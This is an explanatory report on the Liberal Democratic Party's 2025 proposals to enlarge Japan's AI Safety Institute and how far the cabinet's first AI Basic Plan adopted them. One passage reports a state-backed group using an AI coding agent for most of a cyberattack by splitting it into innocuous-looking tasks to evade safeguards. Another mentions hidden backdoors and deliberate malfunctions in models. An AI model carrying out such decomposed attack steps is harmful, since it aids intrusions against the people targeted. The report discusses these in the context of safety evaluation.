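# The Liberal Democratic Party's Proposals for Japan's First AI Basic Plan (2025)

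## The law, the plan and the safety institute before December 2025

Japan's first general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), obliges the government to adopt a national plan for AI. The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has led most Japanese governments since 1955, had been publishing white papers on AI since 2023. Four days before the cabinet's decision, it issued a one-page emergency proposal to enlarge and refinance the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small public body that works on how to test AI systems for safety.

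Party and government overlap heavily in Japan. The LDP's president is normally the prime minister, and LDP members of parliament move in and out of ministerial posts. Judging how far the plan followed the party's requests therefore requires knowing who drafts which documents, and when.

### What the Act requires

The government wanted a law because it judged that Japan was behind in AI. In 2024 only around 20% of individuals and 50% of companies used AI, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government’s AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025). Officials also cited widespread public unease about AI. Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the plan and the body that drafts it took effect on 1 September, according to a summary in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025).

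The Act has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions, and most of it assigns work to the state. Three articles in the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), matter most here.

Article 18 requires the government to draw up the plan, which must set out the government's basic policy for promoting AI research, development and use, the measures it should take, and anything else needed to carry them out. The prime minister submits the draft to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes the plan without delay. Changes follow the same procedure, so a government can rewrite the plan without parliament's approval.

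Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in keeping with international norms. The main model for these guidelines was the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7.

Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI have infringed people's rights. Based on its findings, it is to give guidance, advice and information to companies, research institutes and others, or take "other necessary measures".

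None of these articles carries a penalty. Article 7 says businesses "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but the Act sets no fine for refusing, and developers need no licence to release a model. Some experts saw this as a weakness. On 2 June, a member of the AI Strategy Council, the expert group that advised the government before the new law's own bodies existed, acknowledged the criticism but defended the approach. The member suggested that authorities with strong penalties often hesitate to use them in grey areas, whereas a law without penalties lets officials and companies raise problems early. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), contain no example of such hesitation, so the argument is better read as a hope about how officials will behave than as evidence.

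The Act also does not mention AISI. The cabinet and ministries decide the institute's tasks, staff and funding, so a sentence about it in the Basic Plan matters more than it would if parliament had set these by law.

### Who drafts the plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the entire cabinet, formally drafts the plan. The prime minister chairs it, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies. Under Article 26, the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries, runs the headquarters' affairs.

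The Cabinet Office's AI policy office, part of its secretariat for science, technology and innovation, drafted the plan. The headquarters, a committee of all ministers, met too briefly to write it line by line. Its first meeting lasted 20 minutes and its third lasted ten. The office took comments from a promotion council of officials, which coordinated the ministries under the AI strategy minister, and from an expert panel, which gave outside advice.

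Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chairs that panel. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) lists sixteen members at its first meeting, including academics, lawyers and executives from Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also a member, so the institute was represented in the drafting process from the start, apart from anything the LDP requested on its behalf.

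### From the first outline to the cabinet decision

Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, ordered the plan at the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 2 June and wanted it by winter. He asked that it explain clearly how daily life would change, especially outside the big cities, and include measures on "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines.

The headquarters first met on 12 September. According to the minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), Ishiba set four headings for the plan: using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy, and working alongside AI. The Japan Times reported that ministers already had a draft outline at the meeting. Its four policies match those in the adopted plan. The expert panel began work on 19 September.

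Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba as prime minister on 21 October, and Kimi Onoda took over the AI brief from Minoru Kiuchi. The four headings stayed the same, but the emphasis shifted, at least as Onoda presented it to the expert panel on 4 November. She placed AI within Takaichi's programme of "crisis-management investment", public and private spending meant to protect the country against economic and security risks. Onoda also wanted to speed up work on strengthening AISI, and reminded the panel that the institute was set up when Takaichi was science and technology minister.

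At the same meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, proposed using the budgets and staffing of American and European institutes as a benchmark for AISI, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025). Murakami compared AISI's staffing unfavourably with that of its British counterpart. The government had therefore heard the idea of measuring AISI against foreign institutes more than six weeks before the LDP's emergency proposal.

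The Cabinet Office's fuller outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, went to the headquarters in November. It already promised a "fundamental strengthening" of AISI, including the ability to evaluate AI models on more than safety, but gave no staffing target. The public submitted 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the separate guidelines required by Article 13 during the comment period from 21 to 27 November.

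The panel discussed the full draft on 5 December. Murakami told members that AISI was short of people and money compared with institutes abroad, and that the goal was to double it. Ren Ito of Sakana AI supported a wider role for the institute but wanted a basic discussion of which functions it should have, rather than giving it all of them. Members left the final text to Matsuo, according to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025).

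The headquarters approved the draft plan as proposed on the morning of 19 December, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025). The LDP's emergency proposal bears the same date. A paper issued that day could hardly have changed the text unless the party had passed its content to the drafters beforehand, which is entirely possible in Japanese politics. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported.

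### The party's bodies and its review of government documents

The LDP has its own "headquarters" in this field, which can be confusing. The Digital Society Promotion Headquarters is part of the LDP's Policy Research Council, which develops the party's policies. The title page of the emergency proposal, Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), lists both bodies and the AI and web3 Subcommittee under them.

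The AI Strategy Headquarters is established by law and can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations. Its draft becomes government policy once the cabinet approves it. The party's body, made up of LDP politicians, has no such powers. It questions officials and company representatives and then publishes proposals to the government, but no ministry has a legal duty to act on them.

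The party's leverage comes mainly from a custom called prior review. Since 1962 the LDP has expected governments it leads to show it their bills before the cabinet decides on them. A bill goes first to the division of the Policy Research Council that covers the ministry concerned, then to that council's deliberation board, and finally to the party's General Council, whose approval normally commits LDP members to vote for the bill. Important government plans often go through a similar process, although the law does not require it. Officials who expect to face a party division have good reason to find out early what its members want.

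It is unclear whether the AI Basic Plan went through prior review by the LDP. There is no record of one in the government's minutes of the headquarters meetings of 12 September and 19 December, or of the panel meetings of 4 November and 5 December. This is weak evidence, because party review takes place in the LDP's own meetings and government minutes would have little reason to record it. The two weeks between the panel's last discussion and the headquarters' approval left time for a review.

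### AISI in late 2025

AISI grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes around the time of the summit, and Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, ordered a Japanese one that December. It opened in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, hosts it.

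The Cabinet Office's slides for a January 2026 meeting of ministry officials, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, list the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency as the ministries responsible for the AI Safety Institute (AISI). They also list thirteen government bodies and five research organisations that work with the institute. The Cabinet Office was one of the thirteen. It steered AI policy as a whole but had no formal responsibility for AISI.

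The institute had three tasks: to study and draft standards for safety evaluation, to work out how to carry it out in practice, and to cooperate with its counterparts abroad. *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (城内, 2025) describes its best-known products, two guides from September 2024. One sets out what to examine when judging whether an AI system is safe. The other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) lists further guidebooks on data quality, the work of chief AI officers and responding to AI incidents. Abroad, AISI led the joint-testing work of an international network of safety institutes. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with the American AI company Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods and developing tools to assess models' capabilities and risks.

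In its January slides, the Cabinet Office said that AISI lacked the research staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. It relied on partners and, more recently, on contractors. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, and AISI published it. Nobody at AISI was checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed this on a shortage of people and money, and compared AISI with foreign institutes that had their own computing resources and carried out pre-release evaluation, the testing of advanced models before their developers offer them to the public.

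The January slides also put numbers on the shortage:

| | Japan's AISI | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 31, including people with concurrent posts elsewhere | 200 or more, about 90 of them specialists (September 2025) | about 30 (2024) |
| Staff target | none listed | 300 | 80 |
| Money | ¥380 million, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million initial budget (about ¥20 billion) | $10 million, fiscal 2024 (about ¥1.5 billion) |

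The UK institute had 200 staff, compared with 31 at AISI. The gap in working hours was even wider, because the 31 included people on loan from IPA and the research institute RIKEN who kept their other jobs. Murakami, the director, was also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

The UK institute's initial funding of £100 million (about ¥20 billion) was about 53 times the ¥380 million that AISI received in a single supplementary budget, a one-off top-up that the government adds during the fiscal year. This ratio doesn't compare annual spending, because the two sums cover different periods. The £100 million was not a yearly budget, and the ¥380 million leaves out any regular funding that reached AISI through IPA. If the British money had lasted three years, to take an arbitrary example, the yearly ratio would fall to about 18 to 1. The gap is large on any reasonable assumption.

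In the same slides, the Cabinet Office described AISI's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of both Britain and the United States. The American centre does receive about four times as much money, but the Cabinet Office's own table contradicts the claim about staff. It lists about 30 for the American centre, though that figure is a year older. Compared with the American centre alone, AISI would have looked underfunded but ordinary in size. The choice of benchmark therefore matters, and the adopted plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), uses the British figures.

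## What the LDP asked for

The emergency proposal of December 2025 concerns one small institute. The LDP set out its broader proposals for national AI policy in three papers published between April 2023 and April 2024, before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act.

### The programme of 2023 and 2024

Masaaki Taira, an LDP politician who later became digital minister, launched the party's AI Project Team in 2023, according to a press release on PR Times (2026). He boasted that when he sets up a project team, its work more or less becomes national policy.

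The team published its first white paper in April 2023, fearing that Japan was falling behind. The English summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023), cites Japan's rank of 29th among 63 countries for digital competitiveness. The team asked for a new national AI strategy and a "command tower", meaning one office to steer AI policy across the ministries. It also wanted both domestic and foreign models to be trained on more Japanese data, because image generators built abroad often drew Japanese subjects badly. It asked the government to consider where it needed new laws, and named serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy as possible areas.

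The LDP first made safety a separate request on 14 December 2023, the month after Britain's AI Safety Summit, in an emergency proposal titled *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party called for an AI safety institute that would span the ministries and bring in experts on national security, cybersecurity and AI. It also asked for guidelines for AI businesses and work towards a law requiring businesses to follow them. Finally, it wanted full-time staff in the office supporting the government's AI policy teams, whose members all had other jobs. The party made much the same complaint about AISI two years later.

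The LDP later took credit for AISI. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the party was following the British and American examples. Kishida, who ordered the institute's creation, was also the LDP's president, so it is hard to separate the party's influence from his own.

The second white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), followed on 11 April 2024. The team had held 33 meetings in less than a year, with guests including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper's main aim was to make Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country", where people understand AI best and can most easily develop and use it.

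Much of the paper is about what developers need. The party wanted a permanent scheme for supplying them with public bodies' data. It asked the government to expand the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a public computing facility, and to start work on a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer that would handle AI as well as simulations. It also wanted financial support for data centres in Japan, partly to avoid relying too heavily on foreign operators.

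The party proposed joint work with the United States and other partners on "AI for science", the use of AI in research such as drug discovery and materials development. It also asked the government to let public research institutes pay for cloud computing across several fiscal years without a break. A laboratory that can commit money for only one year cannot easily plan a long series of experiments.

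The party wanted AISI to be the national hub for evaluating AI safety. The institute would study standards and testing methods, gather specialists, write training materials and consider how outside auditors might check AI systems. The party asked the government to provide the necessary people and money. It did not yet ask AISI to test companies' unreleased models.

### Binding rules for the riskiest models

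The 2024 paper recommended voluntary guidelines for most AI, arguing that rigid rules would lag behind the technology. It asked the government to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework only for models that pose extreme risks.

A working group of volunteers attached to the project team had drafted an outline of such a law in February 2024. The party reproduced it in a slide summary of the white paper, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024). The government would designate developers of foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes, according to the models' size and purpose. Those developers would have to:

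- test models in especially risky areas, using their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, against theft;
- publish their models' abilities and limits.

Industry would turn these duties into detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government, or to a third party such as AISI, on their compliance. The government could inspect their premises and impose fines or criminal penalties for violations. The group left some questions open, including how to measure a model's size and whether the law should cover models not used in any service offered in Japan.

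In the white paper, the party asked the government to draw on the group's ideas but did not endorse every clause. It was still asking for more than parliament enacted in 2025, because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties.

The party and the government consulted some of the same people, so a similar request made by both may not have started with the party. Four of the working group's five members were lawyers. The fifth, Naoto Ikegai, suggested to the government's expert panel in November 2025 that it compare AISI with foreign institutes. Yutaka Matsuo, the panel's chair, had spoken to the party's project team in November 2023 and March 2024.

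### The gap in 2025

On 20 May 2025, eight days before parliament passed the Act, the party's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters gave a report called "Digital Nippon 2025" to the digital minister, Taira, who had founded the party's AI team. According to the Digital Agency's notice, *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025), the party wanted a new push for digitalisation that included data strategy, the practical use of AI and training. These areas overlap with the later plan, but the notice includes no detailed requests on AI.

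No other LDP paper on the coming plan is known from January to November 2025. The party may have published one that is hard to find, or given its views to officials privately. On the available evidence, its detailed programme for the plan was still the one from 2024.

It is also unclear who led the work in December 2025. The emergency proposal names the party bodies responsible but no individuals. *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Takuya Hirai headed the party's digital headquarters, by then renamed, in October 2026, but that does not establish who was in charge ten months earlier.

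### Two goals for AISI

The emergency proposal of 19 December 2025 does not mention the AI Basic Plan. The party asked the government as a whole to strengthen AISI and set two goals for it to reach quickly. The proposal does not cover industrial policy, which the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee took up in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026).

One of the party's goals was for developers around the world to commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models (the most capable at the time) before announcing or offering them. AISI would at first rely on other public agencies and private organisations, and later build its own technical capacity and research facilities. Meanwhile, it would seek cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

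The other goal was the ability to evaluate cybersecurity, in response to what the party called "cyberattacks by AI and defence by AI". The party gave no examples, but the Cabinet Office included several from Anthropic in its January 2026 slides on the party's requests. In one, from September 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out most steps of an attack, from finding weaknesses to extracting data. Humans did 10–20% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small technical tasks, which made the misuse very hard to detect. An evaluator would therefore need to test both whether a model can complete a whole attack and whether its safeguards still work when each step looks harmless.

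### The five requests

The party asked the government to raise AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, with the UK institute as the benchmark for staff numbers and quality. The money was to come from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, which set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen AISI. Even 60 people would be less than a third of the UK institute's staff, and the party gave no date for closing the remaining gap.

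It also asked every ministry to lend officials to AISI, with several from each ministry involved in digital policy. It argued that AI affects every area of government, so each ministry needs people who understand AI safety and security, and that working at AISI would train them. AISI would gain staff who know how hospitals or banks are regulated, but would lose them when their terms ended.

Pay was another obstacle. The party wanted AISI to be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, at salaries above civil-service levels. That would first require changes to the pay system and rules of IPA, AISI's host agency. The UK institute had recruited people from Google and OpenAI, and Japan would compete for similar candidates.

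The request about supervision and funding is the most technical of the five, and probably the most important for AISI's long-term future. The party wanted the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of AISI's work, and wanted both it and the economy ministry to pay regular operating grants. Without these grants, AISI would depend heavily on one-off funding, which is a poor basis for permanent jobs. The existing arrangement was also awkward because the Cabinet Office held the supplementary money but had to transfer it to the economy ministry, which then passed it to IPA. Joint supervision required a change in the law, so it was harder to grant than a staffing target.

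Finally, the party asked the government to consider hosting an AI summit in Japan soon. It hoped to use the summit, and a network of partners that included developing countries, to spread Japan's idea of "trustworthy AI". Japan had launched the Hiroshima AI Process but sent only parliamentary vice-ministers, who rank below ministers, to the British, South Korean and French summits, although Kishida joined the British one online. An early date would be difficult because India was hosting in February 2026 and Switzerland had announced that it would host in 2027.

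### Does evaluation encourage people to use AI?

The party called AISI the core of both the use and the development of trustworthy AI, and said Japan had to strengthen it to combine innovation with risk management. It had given its reasons in the 2024 white paper, which argued that fear of AI's risks makes people and companies hesitate, so a country that reduces those risks will also see more AI use and research. On this view, safety spending is partly industrial policy, which helps explain why a party so keen on AI wanted a bigger safety institute.

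The argument is plausible, but the LDP offered little evidence for it. The party itself gave four reasons why organisations were slow to adopt AI: they did not know what AI could do, lacked the internal arrangements to introduce it, worried about risks and breaking rules, and found the available services inadequate. Trusted evaluation mainly helps with the worry about risks.

AISI may do little even for adoption if it tests for the wrong things. A hospital choosing an AI system wants to know whether it will leak patients' records or invent facts. A test of whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid is valuable for national security but of little use to the hospital. Guidelines and tests for particular industries would do more for adoption, but they would draw on the same small staff as frontier testing.

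### What 60 people could do

Doubling AISI's staff would not double its capacity to test models. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office planned for 13 secondees, mostly mid-level officials on loan for one or two years. Three would run the organisation, one would work with foreign institutes, and five would handle data quality, certification, and guidelines for industries such as health care and finance. Three would deal with security, and one would survey how people use AI. None of the job descriptions mentions testing unreleased models, though the security posts might involve some.

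If the secondees count towards the 60, about 16 of the 29 new posts remain for other recruits. AISI was looking mainly for researchers, and 16 good ones could significantly strengthen an institute that had been unable to run its own evaluations. However, the UK institute already had about 90 specialists.

But headcount may not be the main constraint. The American centre had only about 30 people in 2024 and had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, though it had the advantage of being in the developers' home country. A small team can therefore do some pre-release testing if it has access to models, computing power and the right specialists, which even a team of 60 would need. The Cabinet Office's roadmap reflected this by having AISI build a testing environment before carrying out evaluations. It planned for a staff of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

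### Why would a developer submit a model?

The emergency proposal proposes only cooperation agreements to address this. The Cabinet Office's list of the main items in AISI's existing agreement with Anthropic does not include access to unreleased models.

Developers might still have reasons to take part. AISI could test how a model behaves in Japanese, which American and British evaluators are less likely to do well. A good result might also reassure Japanese companies and ministries considering the product. But an extra evaluation takes time and exposes secrets, and a developer already tested by the American and British institutes may see little benefit in a third evaluation. AISI would have to offer something those institutes do not, and the party did not say what.

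The word "commission" is also unclear, because the party did not say whether developers would pay for the evaluations, who would see the results, or what would happen if AISI found a serious danger shortly before a launch. If developers paid and could keep the results private, AISI would resemble an auditor that depends on its clients, which would be hard to reconcile with the neutral role the government had given it.

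The working group's 2024 outline addressed part of this problem by requiring designated developers to test risky models and report on their compliance, possibly to AISI. The party included no such requirement in the emergency proposal, so AISI would have to rely on persuasion. Compulsory duties came up again in November 2026, when a government working group discussed a draft that included safety obligations for developers of high-performance AI and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

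## How the adopted plan compares with the proposals

Like the LDP's emergency proposal, the AI Basic Plan would double AISI's staff to about 60 people, but it leaves out most of the party's requests on AISI's pay, funding and supervision.

### The plan in outline

The Japanese text is only 15 pages long. Its subtitle, in the English translation from Japan's Cabinet Office, is "'Japan Rebooted' through 'Trustworthy AI'". The government set three principles:

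- promote innovation and reduce risks at the same time;
- respond quickly, by repeatedly checking results and correcting course;
- treat domestic and foreign AI policy as one.

The four policies are the ones Ishiba had set in September: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. The government linked them by arguing that Japan's low use of AI holds back its developers. If offices, hospitals and factories used more AI, they would produce data and run into problems that Japanese companies could build AI to solve. Like the party, the government expected that dealing with the risks would lead people to use AI more.

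Each policy has a list of measures, with the ministries responsible for each. Most measures begin with a verb such as "promote" or "support", and none has a budget attached.

The government committed to revising the plan every year for the time being. By 19 June 2026 it was inviting comments on a draft of the next plan, according to the Cabinet Office. An omission from the first plan therefore mattered less than it would have in a plan meant to last five years.

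### Takaichi's seven instructions

At the AI Strategy Headquarters' meeting on 19 December, Takaichi gave the ministers seven instructions, which the Cabinet Office recorded in the minutes:

1. Make full use of Gennai, the government's own generative AI platform, and open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.
2. Strengthen AISI, aiming for 200 people as in Britain. Onoda and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, were to bring in people from all ministries, industry and academia.
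3. Develop a trustworthy Japanese general-purpose foundation model for robots and other physical AI, under Akazawa.
4. Develop and introduce AI services that address social problems, using more than ¥400 billion of AI measures in the latest economic package, and offer them abroad.
5. Work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible.
6. Promote public and private investment. The government would put more than ¥1 trillion into AI measures and offer new tax breaks.
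7. Start work on the plan at once, and expand it by the summer of 2026 with a roadmap covering investment targets, regulatory reform, training and data. This was Onoda's task.

The instructions are not part of the plan, and Takaichi could change them without a cabinet decision. But they are more specific than the plan in some ways, because several name a minister or a sum of money. The second and fifth overlap with the party's emergency proposal.

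### The requests on AISI, item by item

| The LDP's request | The plan's text | Takaichi's instructions of 19 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, with the UK institute as the benchmark | Expand staff "immediately" to about twice the current level, with the UK institute's size as the benchmark | Aim for 200 people, as in Britain |
| Second officials from every ministry | Strengthen AISI through a whole-government effort; no mention of secondment | Gather people from all ministries, industry and academia |
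| Let AISI pay experts more than civil-service salaries | Nothing on AISI's pay; a general measure to improve conditions for AI researchers and developers | Nothing |
| Make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of AISI's work | Cabinet Office is the lead ministry for strengthening AISI; nothing on formal supervision | Orders to both Onoda and Akazawa; nothing on formal supervision |
| Provide regular operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry | Nothing | More than ¥1 trillion for AI measures in general; no sum for AISI |
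| Have developers commission AISI to evaluate frontier models before release | Technical evaluation of AI models; nothing on timing or on commissions from developers | Nothing |
| Give AISI the ability to evaluate cybersecurity | Build a system for security measures as well as evaluation, with AISI at its core | Take every precaution on AI security |
| Host an AI summit in Japan soon | Nothing | Host one as early as possible |

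The three staffing figures are compatible, since the party called 60 only a first step. Takaichi made the British benchmark of 200 a target but set no date for reaching it. AISI would have to grow more than sixfold to meet it.

The party asked for joint supervision, which would have given the Cabinet Office formal authority over AISI's work. The plan instead makes the Cabinet Office the lead ministry for this item, which means it coordinates the other ministries. An early outline of the plan assigned the Cabinet Office that role long before the party published its proposal.

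The plan does not mention grants or special pay, but this is only weak evidence that the government opposed them. It gives no budget for any of its measures, and the government would normally settle grants and pay in the yearly budget and in IPA's own rules.

That explanation does not account for the omission of pre-release evaluation, which concerns AISI's purpose. The government described that purpose in some detail in the plan, including technical evaluation, a grasp of AI's risks, and evaluation of "broader appropriateness" as well as safety. It could have briefly added the testing of unreleased models. It may have left this out because AISI could not yet run its own evaluations, or because no developer had agreed to submit a model. The plan does include testbeds for AI performance and trustworthiness, which would help with such testing later.

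The summit was the most visible item missing from the plan. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* led with the summit and did not mention AISI.

### The wider programme

The rest of the plan is better compared with the party's 2024 white paper.

The LDP's white paper is subtitled "towards the world's most AI-friendly country", and the official English translation of the plan states its aim in almost the same words. In Japanese, the government's phrase is narrower. It refers to the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI, and does not mention public understanding. On 4 November, before the plan was adopted in December, an official from the communications ministry had already described this as the aim of the AI Promotion Act.

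The plan partly matches the party's request for public bodies' data. The government undertook to make its data machine-readable and to build platforms for sharing data in fields such as medicine, education and farming. It also planned an early bill to amend the privacy law so that developers could use some personal data without consent if the purpose resembled producing statistics. The item on government data is missing from the early outline but appears in the version opened for comment on 21 November. Between the two versions, Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY asked the expert panel for a target on making official documents readable by AI. His request is a more immediate explanation for the addition than a party paper from 18 months earlier.

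The plan closely matches the party's proposals on computing. It includes a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, more data centres and more computing power for AI research, all of which the party had requested. It goes further than the proposals on chips, power supply and communications networks, but does not mention the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which the party wanted to expand.

The government also adopted "AI for science", with measures on models for the life sciences and materials research, automated experiments and better information systems. But it left out joint work with the United States and multi-year payment for cloud computing, two of the party's more practical ideas. The Cabinet Office's minutes for 5 December show that the education ministry had already secured a large supplementary budget for AI in science, so the policy did not depend on the plan.

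The plan differs most from the proposals on binding rules. The LDP's summary of its white paper includes a legal framework for extremely risky models, but the plan has neither such a framework nor a separate category for high-risk models. The government relied on voluntary efforts by businesses, guidelines under Article 13 and investigations under Article 16. The plan's closest step to new legal duties is a review of who should be liable when AI causes accidents or damage.

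In April 2026, the party's AI and web3 panel asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore requests for information, according to the Miami Herald.

### What panel members and the public said

Public comments on the outline give some idea of who else was trying to change the plan. The Cabinet Office received 171 comments from organisations and 432 from individuals. It published an edited selection with replies, which may not reflect the balance of opinion across all the comments.

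Copyright was a frequent concern. One commenter asked the government to make sure that Japan, in becoming the most AI-friendly country, did not also become the one with the least respect for copyright. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wanted a new law. It complained that AI companies were using news without permission and that AI search answers kept readers away from publishers' websites. It also thought the outline put too much emphasis on using and developing AI.

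The association also doubted that the government wanted to hear the public's views, since the comment period lasted less than a week. Officials replied that they had set the period to meet the goal of finishing the plan by the end of the year. They said they would take the association's other points into account in future policy, the same reply they gave to most critical comments.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, had different complaints. It found the outline too complacent and suggested a blunt warning that Japan had lost in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too. It wanted tax breaks specific to AI and a check that any measures following AISI's evaluations would not amount to excessive regulation. It also asked for changes to the rules protecting licensed professions, noting that in August 2025 the justice ministry had said an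 AI service summarising articles on employment questions might break the law against practising law without a licence. The association agreed with the newspapers that a week was too short, and suggested a month.

Some comments changed the text. After one person compared the phrase "human capabilities" to wartime propaganda, officials agreed to explain it more carefully, and later drafts list creativity, judgement and communication among these capabilities. Another commenter warned that insisting too much on domestic AI could cut Japan off from international standards, and officials added references to working with other countries. Supporters of AISI wanted it to develop comprehensive evaluation methods and play a leading role abroad. No published comment proposed a staffing target.

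The expert panel had mixed success in influencing the plan. On 4 November two members, Arisa Ema and Yuko Harayama, objected to the word "counteroffensive" (the official translation has "strategic offensive"). Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it, and Harayama thought it made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. The government kept the word, and Takaichi used it on 19 December. Harayama also wanted the risks to include dependence on AI, and the next version of the outline listed "excessive dependence".

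The lawyer Atsushi Okada told the panel on 5 December that the draft put too much emphasis on paying copyright holders and should give equal weight to transparency. The approved text puts transparency first. It drops an earlier promise of guidelines on payment but still aims to promote payment, and it adds a consultation service for people whose rights AI has infringed.

Members disagreed about who should monitor AI policy. Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo wanted a specialist organisation inside the government to track progress and act as a think tank, because he did not think a larger AISI would be enough. Murakami, AISI's director, argued against creating new bodies while skilled people were scarce. The government did not create a new body in the plan, but it added a commitment to set benchmarks and monitor results.

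The longest argument was over numerical targets. At the November meeting, the Cabinet Office recorded several requests for them and warnings that ministries might pursue the numbers for their own sake. Tetsuro Fukunaga, a senior Cabinet Office official, promised to look for a balanced set of targets. By December the government had decided that it was too early to set targets for AI use or investment. The plan's only numerical target is to double AISI's staff.

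### Did the party change the plan?

The number was a late addition. The early outline and the version opened for comment both include a "fundamental strengthening" of AISI but give no figure. The full draft of early December added that the whole government would take part and that the work would cover security, but it still had no figure. The doubling and the British benchmark appear in the draft that ministers approved on 19 December.

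The drafters probably added the staffing target in the week after the panel's meeting on 5 December. On 12 December, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported the doubling, and also that the government had submitted the draft to the LDP's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters on 10 December. The party seems to have received a revised version, because the article quotes a line about Japan's lag growing more conspicuous every year and mentions a plan to have managers in ministries lead the way in using AI. Both appear in the approved text but not in the early-December draft.

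According to the report, an LDP body received the plan nine days before ministers approved it. It is not known whether the plan then went through the rest of the party's review process.

The number may have come from the party. LDP politicians could have asked officials for it privately and published their proposal later. The number appeared in the same week as the party's meeting, and the government had refused similar targets elsewhere. The party had also been asking for more people and money for AISI since 2024.

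But officials could also have taken the figure from their own expert panel, where Ikegai had proposed foreign benchmarks and Murakami had spoken of doubling before the party's meeting.

The wording of the emergency proposal suggests that the party was partly following the government. It calls for a system that can carry out evaluations of "broader appropriateness" and security measures, through a whole-government effort, and the government's early-December draft had used nearly identical Japanese phrases. Either the party had that draft when it wrote its paper, or some of the same people worked on both. The money for AISI was also in a supplementary budget that ministries were already discussing on 5 December.

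But the party cannot have copied everything from the plan, because none of the drafts mentions a summit in Japan or staff from every ministry. Both ideas appear on 19 December in the party's proposal and in Takaichi's instructions, and the two sides are very unlikely to have arrived at them separately. Takaichi was both prime minister and party president, so they could easily have coordinated. Her instructions still differed from the party's list, since she added the target of 200 and left out pay, grants and joint supervision.

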